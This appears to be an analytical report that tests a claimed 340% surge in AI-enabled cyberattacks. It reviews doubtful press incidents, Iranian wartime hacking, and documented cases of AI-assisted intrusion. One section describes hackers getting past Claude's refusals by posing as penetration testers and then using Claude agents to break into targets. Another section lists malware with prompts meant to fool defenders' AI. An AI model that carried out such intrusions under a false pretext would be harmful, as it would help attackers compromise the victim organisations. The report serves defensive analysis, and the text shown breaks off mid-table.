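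A journalist could easily have got the ranking of a real breach wrong, but the dates are harder to explain. If the attackers got in on 1 October at the earliest and went undetected for 92 days, UnitedHealth could not have found them before 1 January. It would have had at most eight days to investigate, count 89 million patients and make an announcement. That isn't impossible if the attackers copied a single well-organised database, but it would be extraordinarily fast.

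Change Healthcare took far longer to count the people affected. It filed its first formal report with HHS in July 2024, five months after the attack, and gave a placeholder of 500 people because it was still counting. By October it had sent about 100 million notices. The estimate of people affected rose to about 190 million in January 2025 and to 192.7 million that July, more than 17 months after the attack.

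US law would also have required the company to disclose the breach publicly. A health insurer must report any breach affecting 500 or more people to HHS within 60 days of discovering it. It must also write to the people affected and, if more than 500 of them live in one state, notify prominent media there. HHS checks the report, usually within 14 days, and then adds it to a public list. If UnitedHealth had found the breach by 9 January, its report would have been due by 10 March and should have appeared on the list by about 24 March, a week before the article.

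These deadlines can slip, as they did with Change Healthcare, but that attack disrupted medical care across the United States and was widely known long before the paperwork was complete. According to the newspaper, UnitedHealth had already publicly disclosed this incident, so there should have been a press release and extensive news coverage even if the formal report was late. Tens of millions of patients should also have started receiving letters.

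Later summaries do not seem to include such a breach. *UnitedHealthcare Data Breach* (Petrino, 2026), a consumer guide to the company's major incidents from June 2026, lists "two ransomware attacks" and reports that nearly 200 million Americans had data exposed. A third incident involving stolen passwords and 89 million patients would have belonged in that guide. The HHS list would settle the question, but the breach very probably did not happen in anything like the form the newspaper described.

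### JPMorgan Chase, December 2025

According to Khaleej Times, JPMorgan Chase disclosed on 3 December 2025 that criminals had made $267 million of unauthorised trades by using AI-generated voices to get past the bank's telephone checks. The voices reportedly copied customers' speech patterns and vocabulary as well as their sound. This is the most plausible of the unconfirmed incidents, because voice cloning is cheap and some financial firms identify customers by phone.

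The JPMorgan claim is also harder to test than the blackout or the UnitedHealth breach. The SEC requires listed companies to report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important enough to matter to investors. A $267 million fraud would clearly be material for most companies, but JPMorgan might reasonably have decided otherwise, since it made a profit of $57 billion in 2025, about $156 million a day. The $267 million was also the value of the trades, and the bank's loss could have been much smaller if it reversed most of them.

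For the same reason, the bank's accounts can't settle the question. In February 2026 its management and its auditor, PricewaterhouseCoopers, concluded that its financial controls had been effective at the end of 2025, and management found no material weakness. A fraud worth less than two days' profit need not have changed that conclusion. JPMorgan Chase's *Form 10-K*, its annual report to the SEC, warns investors that criminals may "manipulate verification processes" and that this could lead to unauthorised transactions. The warning fits the alleged fraud quite well, but it describes a risk and doesn't mention any actual case.

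The share price doesn't help either. JPMorgan's shares fell 4.7% on 9 December, six days after the alleged disclosure, but Bloomberg's *JPMorgan Drops as Bank Warns of Higher-Than-Expected Costs* (2025) attributed the fall to a forecast of higher spending. That was the biggest fall in eight months, so the shares can't have fallen further on 3 December. But a loss of this size might well have had little effect on the price.

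The best reason for doubt is that the newspaper described a public disclosure on a particular day. If JPMorgan made one, it and the news stories about it should be easy to find. The theft of $267 million from the largest American bank with cloned voices would have been one of the most famous frauds of the year, and companies selling protection against deepfakes would have cited it. The web searches found no such stories. It remains quite possible that the bank discovered a fraud, repaid its customers and told only its regulators, which would leave no public trace. But then the newspaper would be wrong about the disclosure, and it would be unclear how the newspaper learned of the fraud.

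### PharmaSiphon, November 2025

The last incident is the vaguest. Khaleej Times described malware called PharmaSiphon, which used machine learning to work out which of a drug company's files were most valuable and copied only those. It sent them out during business hours in normal amounts so the traffic looked like ordinary work. It ran for 127 days before anyone noticed. The newspaper did not identify the victim, its country or the investigators, or say how much was lost. If someone found the malware in November 2025, it had been running since late June or July, well before the start of the reported surge.

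A theft like this could easily stay secret. Laws on reporting breaches mostly protect personal data, not drug formulas or trial plans. The company would also have good reasons to say nothing, since an announcement could alarm investors and reveal its work to competitors. If it was privately owned, it might have no investors to inform.

The malware's name is slightly easier to trace than the theft. Analysts who study malware usually name it, and they often publish their findings so that other companies can look for the same code. Public catalogues such as Malpedia then collect the names. It is mildly suspicious that PharmaSiphon is mentioned nowhere else on the web. But security firms also write private reports for paying clients, and they often give the same malware different names, so the code could be in a public catalogue under another name.

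The only remaining evidence is the newspaper's report, which is less credible given its claims about the blackout and the UnitedHealth breach. A reader who began 90% confident that PharmaSiphon was real should now be less confident. If that reader dropped to 30%, and thought a real theft had an 80% chance of leaving no trace, the lack of a trace would lower the estimate to about 26%.

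## Cyberattacks of the Iran war and the part AI played in them

Most of the newspaper's five incidents are doubtful or false, but Iran and its supporters did carry out many real cyberattacks after 28 February. Security researchers found signs that Iranian hackers had used AI to write some of their malware. But the most damaging attacks exploited equipment left open to the internet and administrators' own tools, and no investigator appears to have found that AI carried out the break-ins. The war seems mainly to have brought more attacks of familiar kinds, with AI speeding up some of the preparation.

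### Hacktivists on Telegram

The first wave came from hacktivists, people who hack in support of a political cause. By 2 March more than 60 groups had claimed attacks. Many coordinated on the messaging app Telegram and repeated each other's claims there. Cypherleak, a security firm in the UAE, tracked these posts, and the Abu Dhabi newspaper The National published the firm's findings on 10 April. The groups included 313 Team, DieNet and Fatimion Cyber Team. Cypherleak's founder, Mohamed Belarbi, said they were not part of the Iranian state but "independent actors seeking visibility and credibility".

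In early March, Belarbi estimated that about 90% of the claimed attacks were denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until real visitors can't reach it. About 10% were claims of intrusion. The usual targets were government portals and other prominent sites, and many posts announced attacks lasting about an hour. CybelAngel's *Heightened Cyber Threats Following US–Israel–Iran Military Actions* also describes disruption rather than sophisticated intrusion, and mentions hackers defacing the websites of shops and restaurants in the UAE. Flooding a website doesn't give the attacker access to it, so about 90% of the claimed attacks would not have been breaches even if every claim were true.

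By April, only a small share of the posts were about denial-of-service attacks. More of the groups and criminals on Telegram now claimed to have stolen data, gained lasting access to networks or made money. They named banks, aviation systems and platforms linked to the police. In Saudi Arabia, the number of posts about cyberattacks rose from 55 to about 872 by 6 April.

This probably reflects some real change in attackers' behaviour, but Cypherleak counted posts, not attacks. Outsiders can rarely check a claim of secret access to a bank, while anyone can see whether a website is down. Some of the apparent shift towards serious intrusions may therefore have been a shift towards claims that are harder to disprove.

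Data from Positive Technologies, a Russian security company, is a better guide to the total volume of attacks. The first quarter of 2026 accounted for 51% of the cyberattacks it recorded in the Middle East in the year to March. That is about three times the average of the other three quarters, one of which included the start of an earlier escalation with Iran in June 2025. Attacks of all kinds therefore rose by roughly 200% in the region closest to the fighting, less than the 340% reported for AI-enabled breaches.

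### What the blackout in Iran changed

Iran's state hackers started the war in poor conditions. Internet connectivity in Iran fell to between 1% and 4% of normal for more than 60 hours, and the country was largely cut off from the outside internet for 88 days, according to *Iran War Cyber Threat Landscape*, a midyear review by the American security company SentinelOne.

Check Point Research's *Handala Hack* (2026) describes how the war affected Handala, an important hacking group. Handala presents itself as pro-Palestinian activists, but Check Point attributes it to hackers working for Iran's Ministry of Intelligence and Security. After an earlier internet shutdown in January, they began connecting through Starlink, the satellite internet service. Once the war started, they struggled to hide their location and sometimes connected to victims directly from Iranian IP addresses. Seyed Yahya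 Hosseini Panjaki, the official said to have supervised them, was reportedly killed in Israel's first strikes.

The blackout limited these groups but did not stop them. Hacktivists abroad did not depend on Iranian connections, and some state hackers had gained access to their victims before the war. Check Point believes that in one recent Handala attack, someone had entered the network several months before the destruction began. MuddyWater, the espionage group whose February campaign ADGM described, had broken into the networks of a US bank, a US airport and the Israeli branch of an American software supplier. SentinelOne warned against assuming that MuddyWater did so to prepare for war, since it may only have wanted information. But access gained for spying can later be used to cause damage.

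### The attack on Stryker

The best-documented attack of the war hit Stryker, an American medical device maker, on 11 March. Handala claimed responsibility and called the attack revenge for a deadly strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab. The US Justice Department later said that Iran's intelligence ministry controlled the website where Handala made the claim.

The attackers misused Stryker's own device management software, Microsoft Intune. It lets a company's IT staff control employees' laptops and phones remotely, and erase them if, for example, they are stolen. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the attackers wiped data from thousands of company devices and briefly disabled electronic ordering. Handala claimed a far larger number, more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices, MassDevice reported. Stryker has not confirmed that figure or Handala's claims about how much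 data the company lost.

A day after the attack, Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) told hospitals that the company had no indication of ransomware or malware. It also said that Stryker's Lifepak devices, which include defibrillators, were safe because they worked independently of the company's network. Stryker later revised the first statement, saying that the attackers had used a malicious file to run commands and hide their activity, but that the file could not spread to other systems.

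The attack disrupted Stryker's order processing, manufacturing and shipping. It also affected some supplies to Britain's National Health Service, which set up a temporary ordering system. Stryker had restored electronic ordering and most manufacturing by late March. On 9 April, 29 days after the attack, it told the SEC that its manufacturing network was fully operational.

Stryker said the attack had a material effect on its first-quarter results but kept its forecast of 8% to 9.5% sales growth for the year, MedTech Dive reported. Adjusted earnings per share fell 8.5% from a year earlier, to $2.60. Finance chief Preston Wells attributed the fall partly to the attack and partly to tariffs and higher interest costs, according to Medical Device Network. The attack also came near the end of the quarter and pushed some sales into the next one, so the 8.5% fall does not measure the cost of the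 attack.

Neither Stryker nor the investigators who have written about the attack appear to have reported any sign of AI. The attackers may have used a chatbot earlier, perhaps to write a phishing email, which would probably have left no trace on the wiped devices. But they did not need AI to erase the devices, because Intune already had a command for that. The public evidence does not support counting this breach as AI-enabled.

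Stryker also filed public reports with the SEC on the day of the attack, the next day and 23 March, according to the law firm Knobbe Martens. The alleged fraud at JPMorgan lacks this kind of public record.

### Other attacks, and how far to believe the attackers

In March, American authorities seized four websites linked to Handala and its sister groups, but Handala was back online the next day. Over the following months it claimed more American victims, and again claimed much more damage than anyone confirmed.

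| Date | Victim | Handala's claim | What others confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Stryker | Erased more than 200,000 systems, servers and mobile devices | Thousands of devices wiped, and about a month of disruption |
| 1 April | St. Joseph County, Indiana | Took 2 terabytes of data, including police reports and death certificates | A hack of outside fax systems, with no release of sensitive data |
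| June | California Water Service | Could have cut off the water | Access to billing data and a positioning system for field crews, with no known disruption |

SentinelOne found this to be a general pattern and advised analysts to ask for stronger evidence the more severe the claimed attack. A screenshot of a water company's control panel shows, at most, that someone could see the panel. To show that the intruder could change a setting, or that the change affected the water, an analyst needs further evidence, such as logs or test results.

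The strongest evidence of wartime attacks on American industrial equipment is a 7 April warning from six US government agencies. They said hackers linked to Iran were attacking programmable logic controllers, the small computers that run machinery such as pumps and valves. The hackers had altered files and operators' displays at government, water and energy sites, in several cases disrupting operations and causing financial losses. The hackers could reach the controllers because the owners had connected them directly to the internet. SentinelOne also blamed such attacks on weak passwords and poor control of remote access.

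In late July, hackers attacked about 36 water systems in Minnesota. Around the same time, an attack cut off remote monitoring of water and sewers in a Michigan township, although both services continued, according to DysruptionHub's *Alpena Township, Michigan, restores water and sewer monitoring after cyberattack*. US officials suspect Iran in a series of attacks on water systems across at least seven states. These attacks came after the 340% article, so they can't support its figure, but they suggest that Iran's campaign did not end with the ceasefire.

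### Signs of AI in Iranian malware

Check Point found that Handala had probably used AI in an attack on an unnamed victim. The hackers destroyed data with their own wiping malware, a short script and a legitimate encryption program, and also deleted data by hand. The script's structure and detailed comments suggested that AI had helped write it. The script deleted everything in users' folders and then filled the disk with copies of a Handala file.

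The group did use AI here, but it probably made little difference. A competent programmer could write such a script in well under an hour, and the other three methods would have done great damage without the script. Check Point found that the group's methods had changed little since 2024 and still relied on people working by hand inside the victim's network.

A second group, Nimbus Manticore, seems to have relied on AI more. It has links to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the powerful military force that answers to Iran's supreme leader, and it mainly spies on defence, aviation and telecoms companies. Check Point Research's *Fast and Furious* (2026) described three waves of its attacks:

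- In February, before the war, it sent fake job offers to employees of software and aviation companies.
- During the fighting, it posed as an American airline and spread a doctored installer for the video-calling program Zoom. This installed the real Zoom along with MiniFast, new malware that gave the hackers control of the computer.
- In April, after the ceasefire, it built a fake download page for a database program and pushed the page up the results of search engines such as Bing.

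Check Point's researchers thought AI had helped write both MiniFast and the programs that installed it. The code checked for errors even around trivial steps, its parts had long descriptive names, and it contained many detailed status messages. Sergey Shykevich, who manages threat intelligence at Check Point, called these features "strong indicators" in a statement to The Hacker News (2026).

Careful human programmers also write like this, so the evidence is circumstantial. The inference is probably right, though, because the researchers found several of these habits together in more than one program, and because the group produced the new malware quickly while its country was at war. SentinelOne cites separate research that found six new variants of remote-control malware, apparently from the same group, between February and April. It concluded that the war had increased the group's pace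 but had not given it a new mission.

If "AI-enabled" is defined loosely, Nimbus Manticore could have added many cases to the total by switching to MiniFast, without breaking into any more companies than before.

### What AI developers saw in their own logs

Investigators usually have to infer AI use from a finished program or email, but the company that runs a chatbot has much more direct evidence because it can read what the user typed.

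In January 2025, more than a year before the war, Google's threat researchers reported that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini chatbot among the state-backed hackers they tracked. The hackers used it for tasks such as researching defence organisations and preparing phishing messages. Google found that AI had made such groups more productive but had not given them new capabilities.

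OpenAI's reports on Iran from 2025 and 2026 mostly concern propaganda. *STORM-2035* (2025) describes banned accounts that asked ChatGPT, in Persian, for batches of short comments in English and Spanish. Fake accounts then posted the comments on X while posing as residents of the countries they were discussing. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a similar Iranian campaign called "Bogus Bylines". The campaign used seven invented Western journalists and nearly 100 articles, and posted more after the war began, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). None of this involved breaking into computers, so it can't have added to the number of breaches.

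OpenAI (2025) said of hacking in general that attackers continued to "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster" and did not gain new offensive abilities from its models. OpenAI has a commercial reason to play down the danger of its products, and it can only see what people do with its own models. An Iranian hacker who ran a freely downloadable model on a private computer would not appear in any developer's logs. But Google and SentinelOne reached similar conclusions from different evidence.

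### What UAE officials said

The strongest claims about Iranian AI came from Mohammed Al Kuwaiti, the UAE's head of cybersecurity. On 1 April, Khaleej Times quoted him as saying that AI in cyber warfare was "previously non-existent, but today it is widespread". He said hackers were using ChatGPT and WormGPT, a chatbot marketed to criminals, to write malicious code, find weaknesses and automate attacks. They were also using AI to write fluent phishing emails that exploited current events. He believed more than 40 proxy groups and sympathisers were involved.

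In the same podcast interview, Al Kuwaiti said that "AI-driven wiper attacks" on private institutions had reached even their backup servers, which would be serious whether or not AI had helped write the malware. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Iran Deploys ChatGPT in Growing Cyber Offensive Against UAE, Says Official* reported the remark, but neither publication named a victim or described the malware.

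Al Kuwaiti may have had good evidence. His office receives reports that private researchers never see, and wartime secrecy could explain why he shared so little. But it is unclear how he knew attackers had used ChatGPT in particular, since an email or a piece of malware rarely shows which AI tool was used to make it. Intelligence services might have captured an attacker's computer or intercepted messages, but he didn't say so.

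Al Kuwaiti's claim that AI was absent before the war is almost certainly wrong. In February, before the first strikes, the UAE itself said it had stopped "terrorist" cyberattacks whose perpetrators used AI to "develop sophisticated offensive tools", according to a report from The National reposted by Threatbeat. Al Kuwaiti's own comments were also inconsistent. At a conference on 1 April, he said that attackers' methods had changed only slightly since before the conflict. In the podcast, he called the country's cyberspace "100 per cent secure" while describing attacks sophisticated enough to reach backup systems.

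### Did AI add skill or volume?

Ayub and Al Kuwaiti believed that the war had turned AI into a general weapon. Ayub told Khaleej Times that attacks now showed a sophistication that "would have seemed like science fiction 24 months ago". The analysts quoted in a May article on the security news site Dark Reading were more cautious. According to a summary of the article on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, AI helps attackers work at greater volume, through more convincing phishing and automated probing, but does not necessarily make them more sophisticated. The most critical threat, according to the summary, is wiper malware, which Iran was using years before the war.

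The best evidence for Ayub's side concerns speed. In July, Fortune (2026) reported findings from Help AG, the cybersecurity arm of the Emirati telecoms company e&. In the first quarter of 2026, Help AG had seen attackers use AI to complete attacks 65% faster than before, with some doing damage less than 40 hours after getting in. If this is accurate, defenders have much less time to react. But about two-thirds of that quarter came before the war, and Help AG sells protection against such attacks.

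The two positions overlap more than either side suggests, partly because speed can make up for a lack of skill. A small team that writes new malware in a week instead of two months can replace its tools as soon as defenders learn to recognise them. Fluent phishing emails may also fool people who would have ignored clumsy ones, so volume and quality can rise together.

Even so, the analysts' view fits the evidence much better. If Iranian hackers had been widely using the deepfakes and AI-written exploits that Ayub described, investigators should have found some in the major cases. Instead, they found misused management software at Stryker, controllers exposed to the internet in the American water and energy attacks, and a simple script in the Handala case. Nimbus Manticore's malware is the best example of AI helping an Iranian group, and it still depended on tricking someone into opening a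 fake job offer or installing a fake program. SentinelOne reached much the same conclusion, calling AI an "efficiency multiplier" for Iranian hackers.

Investigators certainly miss some uses of AI, especially in emails and in research done before an attack, so Iranian hackers probably used it more than the public record shows. This doesn't support the claim that the war caused the change, because investigators would have missed the same uses before the war. Google had already found Iranian hackers using AI for these tasks in January 2025.

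## Intrusions in which investigators found attackers using AI

Two investigations released between October 2025 and March 2026 found much stronger evidence of attackers using AI in real intrusions than anyone has published about Iran's hackers. Neither case has a known link to the war. In one, Chinese spies had an AI agent do most of their hacking. In the other, an unidentified attacker took over a company's cloud account in eight minutes. AI-enabled intrusions were clearly happening before the war, but both cases would be hard to count correctly.

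### The espionage campaign run through Claude

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude AI models, noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Its investigators spent ten days tracing the accounts, banning them and warning affected organisations. In November, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group had targeted about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

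The hackers chose each target and entered it into a program they had built around Claude Code. The program split the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude, which looked for weaknesses, broke in, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to spies. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers pretended to be employees of a security firm testing a client's defences. The hackers stepped in at perhaps four to six points per campaign, for example to approve a break-in or decide which data to take. In one case, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and the human operator then reviewed the results in two to ten minutes.

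There is little doubt that the hackers used AI, because Anthropic could read their requests and Claude's replies. Its estimate that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work is less certain. Anthropic inferred the share from the speed and volume of requests and from patterns of activity, and did not publish the calculation. At the peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several per second. The day after publication, Anthropic corrected an online summary that had given the speed as thousands of requests per second.

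The estimate also seems to leave out the work of building the program. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that people did this work and that it was the hardest part. The hackers also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as a discovery. Even so, Klein thought the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude.

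Several security experts were unconvinced. Daniel Card called the report "a marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. Kevin Beaumont, who had also criticised the MIT ransomware paper, objected that the hackers used only off-the-shelf techniques and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as internet addresses, that other organisations can search for in their own records. The University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* also criticised the lack of indicators. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared them privately with companies and research labs. Jen Easterly, a former head of CISA, wanted to know which tasks AI had really sped up and how often people had to intervene.

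Anthropic benefits from making its AI look powerful, but it also had to admit that its product had helped spies break into government agencies. The critics' objections are strongest against the 80% to 90% estimate, which nobody outside the company can check. They give little reason to doubt that the campaign happened or that Claude did much of the work. Reports that only repeat Anthropic's account add no further evidence. CERT-EU's *Cyber Brief (November 2025)* (2025), for example, included the campaign, but its only source was Anthropic.

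Even this well-documented case is easy to miscount. CyberScoop began its article by saying that Anthropic had reported breaches of "at least 30 different organizations", when Anthropic had reported about 30 targets and a handful of intrusions. If the handful was five, CyberScoop overstated the number sixfold. Anthropic also detected the campaign in September, before the six months covered by the 340% figure, but announced it in November, well within them. An analyst who used the announcement date would count these intrusions in the surge instead of the baseline.

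### The eight-minute cloud intrusion

On 28 November 2025 an attacker broke into a company's account at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing power and storage. Brucato and Clark (2026) reconstructed the attack for Sysdig, a cloud security company, in *AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes*. The attacker found valid access keys in storage that the victim had left open to the public, and had an administrator's powers about eight minutes later. The attacker then copied stored passwords, internal files and source code, ran AI models at the victim's expense, and briefly started a computer that would have cost about $23,600 a month. The attacker lost access 1 hour and 51 minutes after breaking in.

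Brucato and Clark had Amazon's log of the attacker's commands and some scripts that the attacker had uploaded. They did not report seeing any prompts, so they had to infer the use of AI from other clues:

- The attacker produced code very quickly, with thorough error handling and explanatory comments in Serbian.
- The attacker tried to enter accounts that did not belong to the victim, including numbers 123456789012 and 210987654321.
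- One script tried to download files from an Anthropic page on GitHub that does not exist.

Some of these clues have other explanations. Amazon's documentation uses 123456789012 as an example account number, so a careless person could have copied it. A person could also have prepared the code in advance. The GitHub address is harder to explain without AI, because people rarely link to a page that never existed, while language models often invent one. Together, the clues make it very likely that AI wrote at least some of the scripts.

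Brucato and Clark's suggestion that AI also made decisions during the attack has less support. They did not estimate how much of the work AI did. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) later described an intrusion from May 2026 as the first that Sysdig had seen an AI agent direct. This implies that a person directed the November attack.

Outside experts mostly questioned how much the AI had mattered. Hackread's *Exposed AWS Credentials Lead to AI-Assisted Cloud Breach in 8 Minutes* reports that Amazon blamed the victim's storage settings, while Jason Soroko, of the security company Sectigo, blamed the "mundane error" of leaving keys in public. Shane Barney of Keeper Security said that AI "doesn't invent new attack vectors here. It removes hesitation". They have a good case, because the attacker got in with keys that anyone could have found, and a skilled person with a ready-made script might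 have been about as fast.

Other writers soon dropped Sysdig's caution. Brucato and Clark had written that the evidence "suggest[s]" the attacker used AI. HotHardware's *AWS Cloud Breach Achieved Admin Access In Record Time* reported as fact that the attacker had used language models to "automate the heavy lifting". The entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, *AI-Assisted Attack Breaches AWS Cloud in Under 10 Minutes* (2026), also states AI use as fact, in a summary written by AI. Anyone using that database to count AI-enabled attacks would count this probable case as certain.

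### What AI developers can see

Logs like those in which Google saw Iranian hackers using Gemini are the best evidence of AI use, but they rarely show what happened to the victim. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that in the last quarter of 2025 Google came to understand better how misuse of Gemini led to real attacks, as it saw more links between the two. For example, one group used Gemini to look for particular email accounts and soon sent phishing messages to all of them. A Chinese group used Gemini to research people in Pakistan and later attacked similar targets, but Google did not see it attack the same people. Google did not say whether either group succeeded.

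The user's intentions may also be unclear. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) described a China-linked hacker who got help from Gemini by claiming to be in a hacking competition. A genuine competitor could have sent the same prompts. Even a rough count from logs would require developers to pool their records, since each has logs only for its own models.

### Prompts left inside malware

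Some malware sends requests to an AI model while it runs, and investigators can find the prompts in its code. In November 2025 Google listed five kinds of malware with some AI feature.

| Malware | What the AI feature was for | Status, according to Google |
|---|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Getting a model to write commands for collecting documents | Seen in real operations |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching for secrets with AI tools already on the victim's computer | Seen in real operations |
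| FRUITSHELL | Getting past defenders' AI security tools | Seen in real operations |
| PROMPTFLUX | Getting Gemini to rewrite the malware to avoid detection | Experimental |
| PROMPTLOCK | Getting a model to write scripts for ransomware | Experimental |

PROMPTSTEAL, malware that a Russian state-backed group used against Ukraine, is the clearest case. It queries a language model, which Google had never before seen malware do in a live operation. An investigator who finds its prompts can have little doubt that the attacker used AI.

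A prompt in a file does not prove that an AI-enabled breach took place. PROMPTFLUX was unfinished and could not yet break into a device or network. FRUITSHELL contained prompts meant to fool the defenders' AI, so its operators may not have used AI themselves. Of the five, only PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT had appeared in real operations and used AI to do part of the attacker's work. An analyst who counted all five would report two and a half times as many as met both conditions.

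Searching for prompts also misses the most common uses of AI. When an attacker asks a chatbot to write a program or a phishing email, the result doesn't have to contain the prompt.

### Judging by style and speed

Without the AI developer's logs or a prompt in the malware, investigators have only the emails, files and command records left on the victim's systems. In the campaign that Anthropic investigated, the hackers relied overwhelmingly on standard, freely available tools. A victim's own investigators would have seen a fast attack using familiar software, and might well have missed the use of AI until Anthropic contacted them.

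The quality of code can mislead investigators about whether AI wrote it. In December 2025, researchers at Check Point found VoidLink, new Linux malware that they at first credited to developers with "a high level of technical expertise". Check Point Research's *VoidLink* (2026) later concluded that AI had written almost all of it, probably under one person's direction. The researchers learned this from working files that the developer had accidentally exposed. They had also watched the malware grow much faster than the schedule in those files, according to Security Boulevard's *VoidLink Represents the Future of AI-Developed Malware* (2026). Without the files, investigators might still believe that a well-funded team had written VoidLink. It would not belong in a count of breaches, because nobody had used it in an attack when Check Point reported it.

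Google's researchers examined COINBAIT, a kit for making fake cryptocurrency websites, and took its complex code and wordy status messages as signs of AI. They also had better evidence, because the kit used images hosted by Lovable, a service that builds websites with AI. Without such evidence, investigators may disagree about whether complex code was written by experts or a chatbot.

Speed is a weak clue too, because hackers have long used scripts that work faster than any person. In the report on the May 2026 intrusion, Clark argued that the useful question is whether someone wrote the commands in advance or an AI composed them during the attack. The attacker guessed at the contents of an unfamiliar database and formatted results for a program to read. A note in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", appeared among commands that arrived in quick succession from six internet addresses.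 Clark acknowledged that any one of the formatting habits could appear in a careful person's script. Together, the clues are fairly convincing, but finding them required a detailed record of the commands, which many victims don't keep.

Brucato and Clark expected AI agents to make fewer mistakes like the invented account numbers as the agents improve. An investigator who relies on such mistakes as clues would then miss more AI use each year, even as attackers used AI more.

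### How these errors affect a count

Missed cases lower a count of AI-enabled breaches and false alarms raise it, but the two errors don't reliably cancel out. Suppose attackers used AI in 100 of 1,000 breaches. Investigators recognise 30 of the 100, but they also wrongly suspect AI in 5% of the other 900, or 45 breaches, because the attacker was fast or the code was polished. They would report 75 AI-enabled breaches, which is a quarter too few, and 60% of those would be false alarms.

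Better detection alone could produce the whole 340% increase. If attackers used AI in 100 breaches in each half-year, and investigators recognised 10% of them in the first and 44% in the second, the count would rise from 10 to 44, or 340%. Detection probably didn't improve that much in six months. But smaller increases multiply, so if real growth, better detection and a looser definition each raised the count by 64%, it would also reach about 4.4 times its earlier level.

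Developers got better at detecting misuse during this period. Anthropic expanded its detection after the Chinese campaign, so it would probably have caught more misuse afterwards even if attackers had changed nothing. Companies have also begun to publish more. The malware catalogue Malpedia lists one group code for Anthropic's November 2025 report and 37 for its September 2026 report on misuse. The earlier report covered a single campaign and the later one covered misuse in general, so the difference is very weak evidence that misuse grew.

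Sysdig later introduced a stricter category, the "agentic threat actor", for attackers whose capability comes from an AI agent instead of a person at the keyboard. The cloud intrusion of November 2025 would probably not qualify. TechRadar reported that Michael Siegel, who co-wrote the withdrawn MIT paper, responded to its critics by saying that AI use in ransomware was increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it".

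Case reports cannot provide that measure, because companies choose which cases to publish. Anthropic presented its case as the first of its kind, and Sysdig wrote about an attack that "stood out" for its speed and signs of AI. Neither company said how many other intrusions it had examined in the same months, or how many of those it had checked for AI and found none. Without those numbers, the Chinese campaign and the cloud intrusion could be two of a few dozen such cases or of many thousands.

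## Government counts of attack attempts in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates regularly announces how many cyberattacks its networks face each day. These announcements are good evidence that hostile traffic in the Gulf rose sharply once the war began, probably to at least three times its earlier level. But they cover only one country, and they are poor evidence about breaches because nearly all the attempts failed. They also don't show how many of the attackers used AI.

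### The official figures

The numbers come from the UAE Cyber Security Council and its head, Mohammed Al Kuwaiti, often through the state news agency WAM. They varied widely even before the war. In January 2025 the Council reported more than 200,000 attacks a day on strategic sectors, according to Aletihad's *Cyber Security announces countering 200,000 cyberattacks daily from terrorist groups* (2025). Aletihad's *50,000 electronic attacks countered daily by UAE Cybersecurity Council* (2025) reports that four weeks later Al Kuwaiti gave an average of more than 50,000 a day for "key sectors". The two statements probably covered different organisations or different kinds of event, though attacks could also have fallen by three quarters in a month.

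The most useful baseline dates from 18 February 2026, ten days before the first strikes on Iran. Al Kuwaiti told WAM that 90,000 to 200,000 "breach attempts" hit the UAE's infrastructure every day, according to Aletihad's *71.4% of cyber threats targeting UAE state-sponsored* (2026). He didn't explain the range, which may reflect quiet and busy days.

He gave several other wartime figures besides the tripling to about 600,000 that he reported in Khaleej Times on 1 April. In SC Media's *Iran-linked actors using ChatGPT for cyber ops*, he put the daily number between 500,000 and 700,000. In a radio interview, he gave an average of 600,000 to 800,000 since 28 February, according to Dubai Eye 103.8's *UAE thwarts cyberattacks from Iran amid regional disruptions*. The figure of "more than 800,000" dates back to at least 12 May, when WAM included it in a report on a new project by the Council and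 the security company CPX. Aletihad reprinted that report as *UAE Cyber Security Council, CPX launch ‘UAE Cyber Factory’* (2026).

By August the number had apparently come down again. Ata quoted Al Kuwaiti's figure of about 600,000 in *600,000 attacks a day*. In September Al Kuwaiti reported 640,000 attacks in one day, which The National's *Iran's IRGC behind 'many' cyber attacks on UAE, says security chief* (2026) dated to Tuesday, 15 September.

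The 800,000 figure reappeared in the news in October, when it was five months old. Rasheed, in *UAE faces over 800,000 cyberattacks daily*, mentioned the May announcement well down in the article. Nine days later Pereira, in *Who signs off when AI acts for you?*, wrote that daily attempts had "since climbed past 800,000". The August and September figures were both lower than May's, but someone reading Rasheed's headline or Pereira's sentence would reasonably conclude that attacks were still increasing in the autumn.

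The Council also announced in October that it had blocked about 750,000 attempts (Abdulhameed, 2026, *UAE thwarts 750,000 cyberattack attempts targeting vital sectors*), but this figure is harder to interpret. The Arabic text of the statement, printed by the newspaper Emarat Al Youm (2026), gives the period only as "the past period". At the August rate, there would be 750,000 attempts in 30 hours. The Council was probably counting something narrower than in its daily figures, so this number can't be added to the series.

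Journalists have also misreported these numbers. Ata's article equated 600,000 attacks a day on the UAE with "416 every second", but the correct rate is about 416 a minute, or seven a second. At 416 a second, the daily total would be about 36 million.

### How large the rise was

Depending on which figures are compared, the wartime rise was anything from 200% to 1,500%.

| Earlier daily figure | Rise to 600,000 (April) | Rise to 800,000 (May) | Rise to 640,000 (September) |
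|---|---|---|---|
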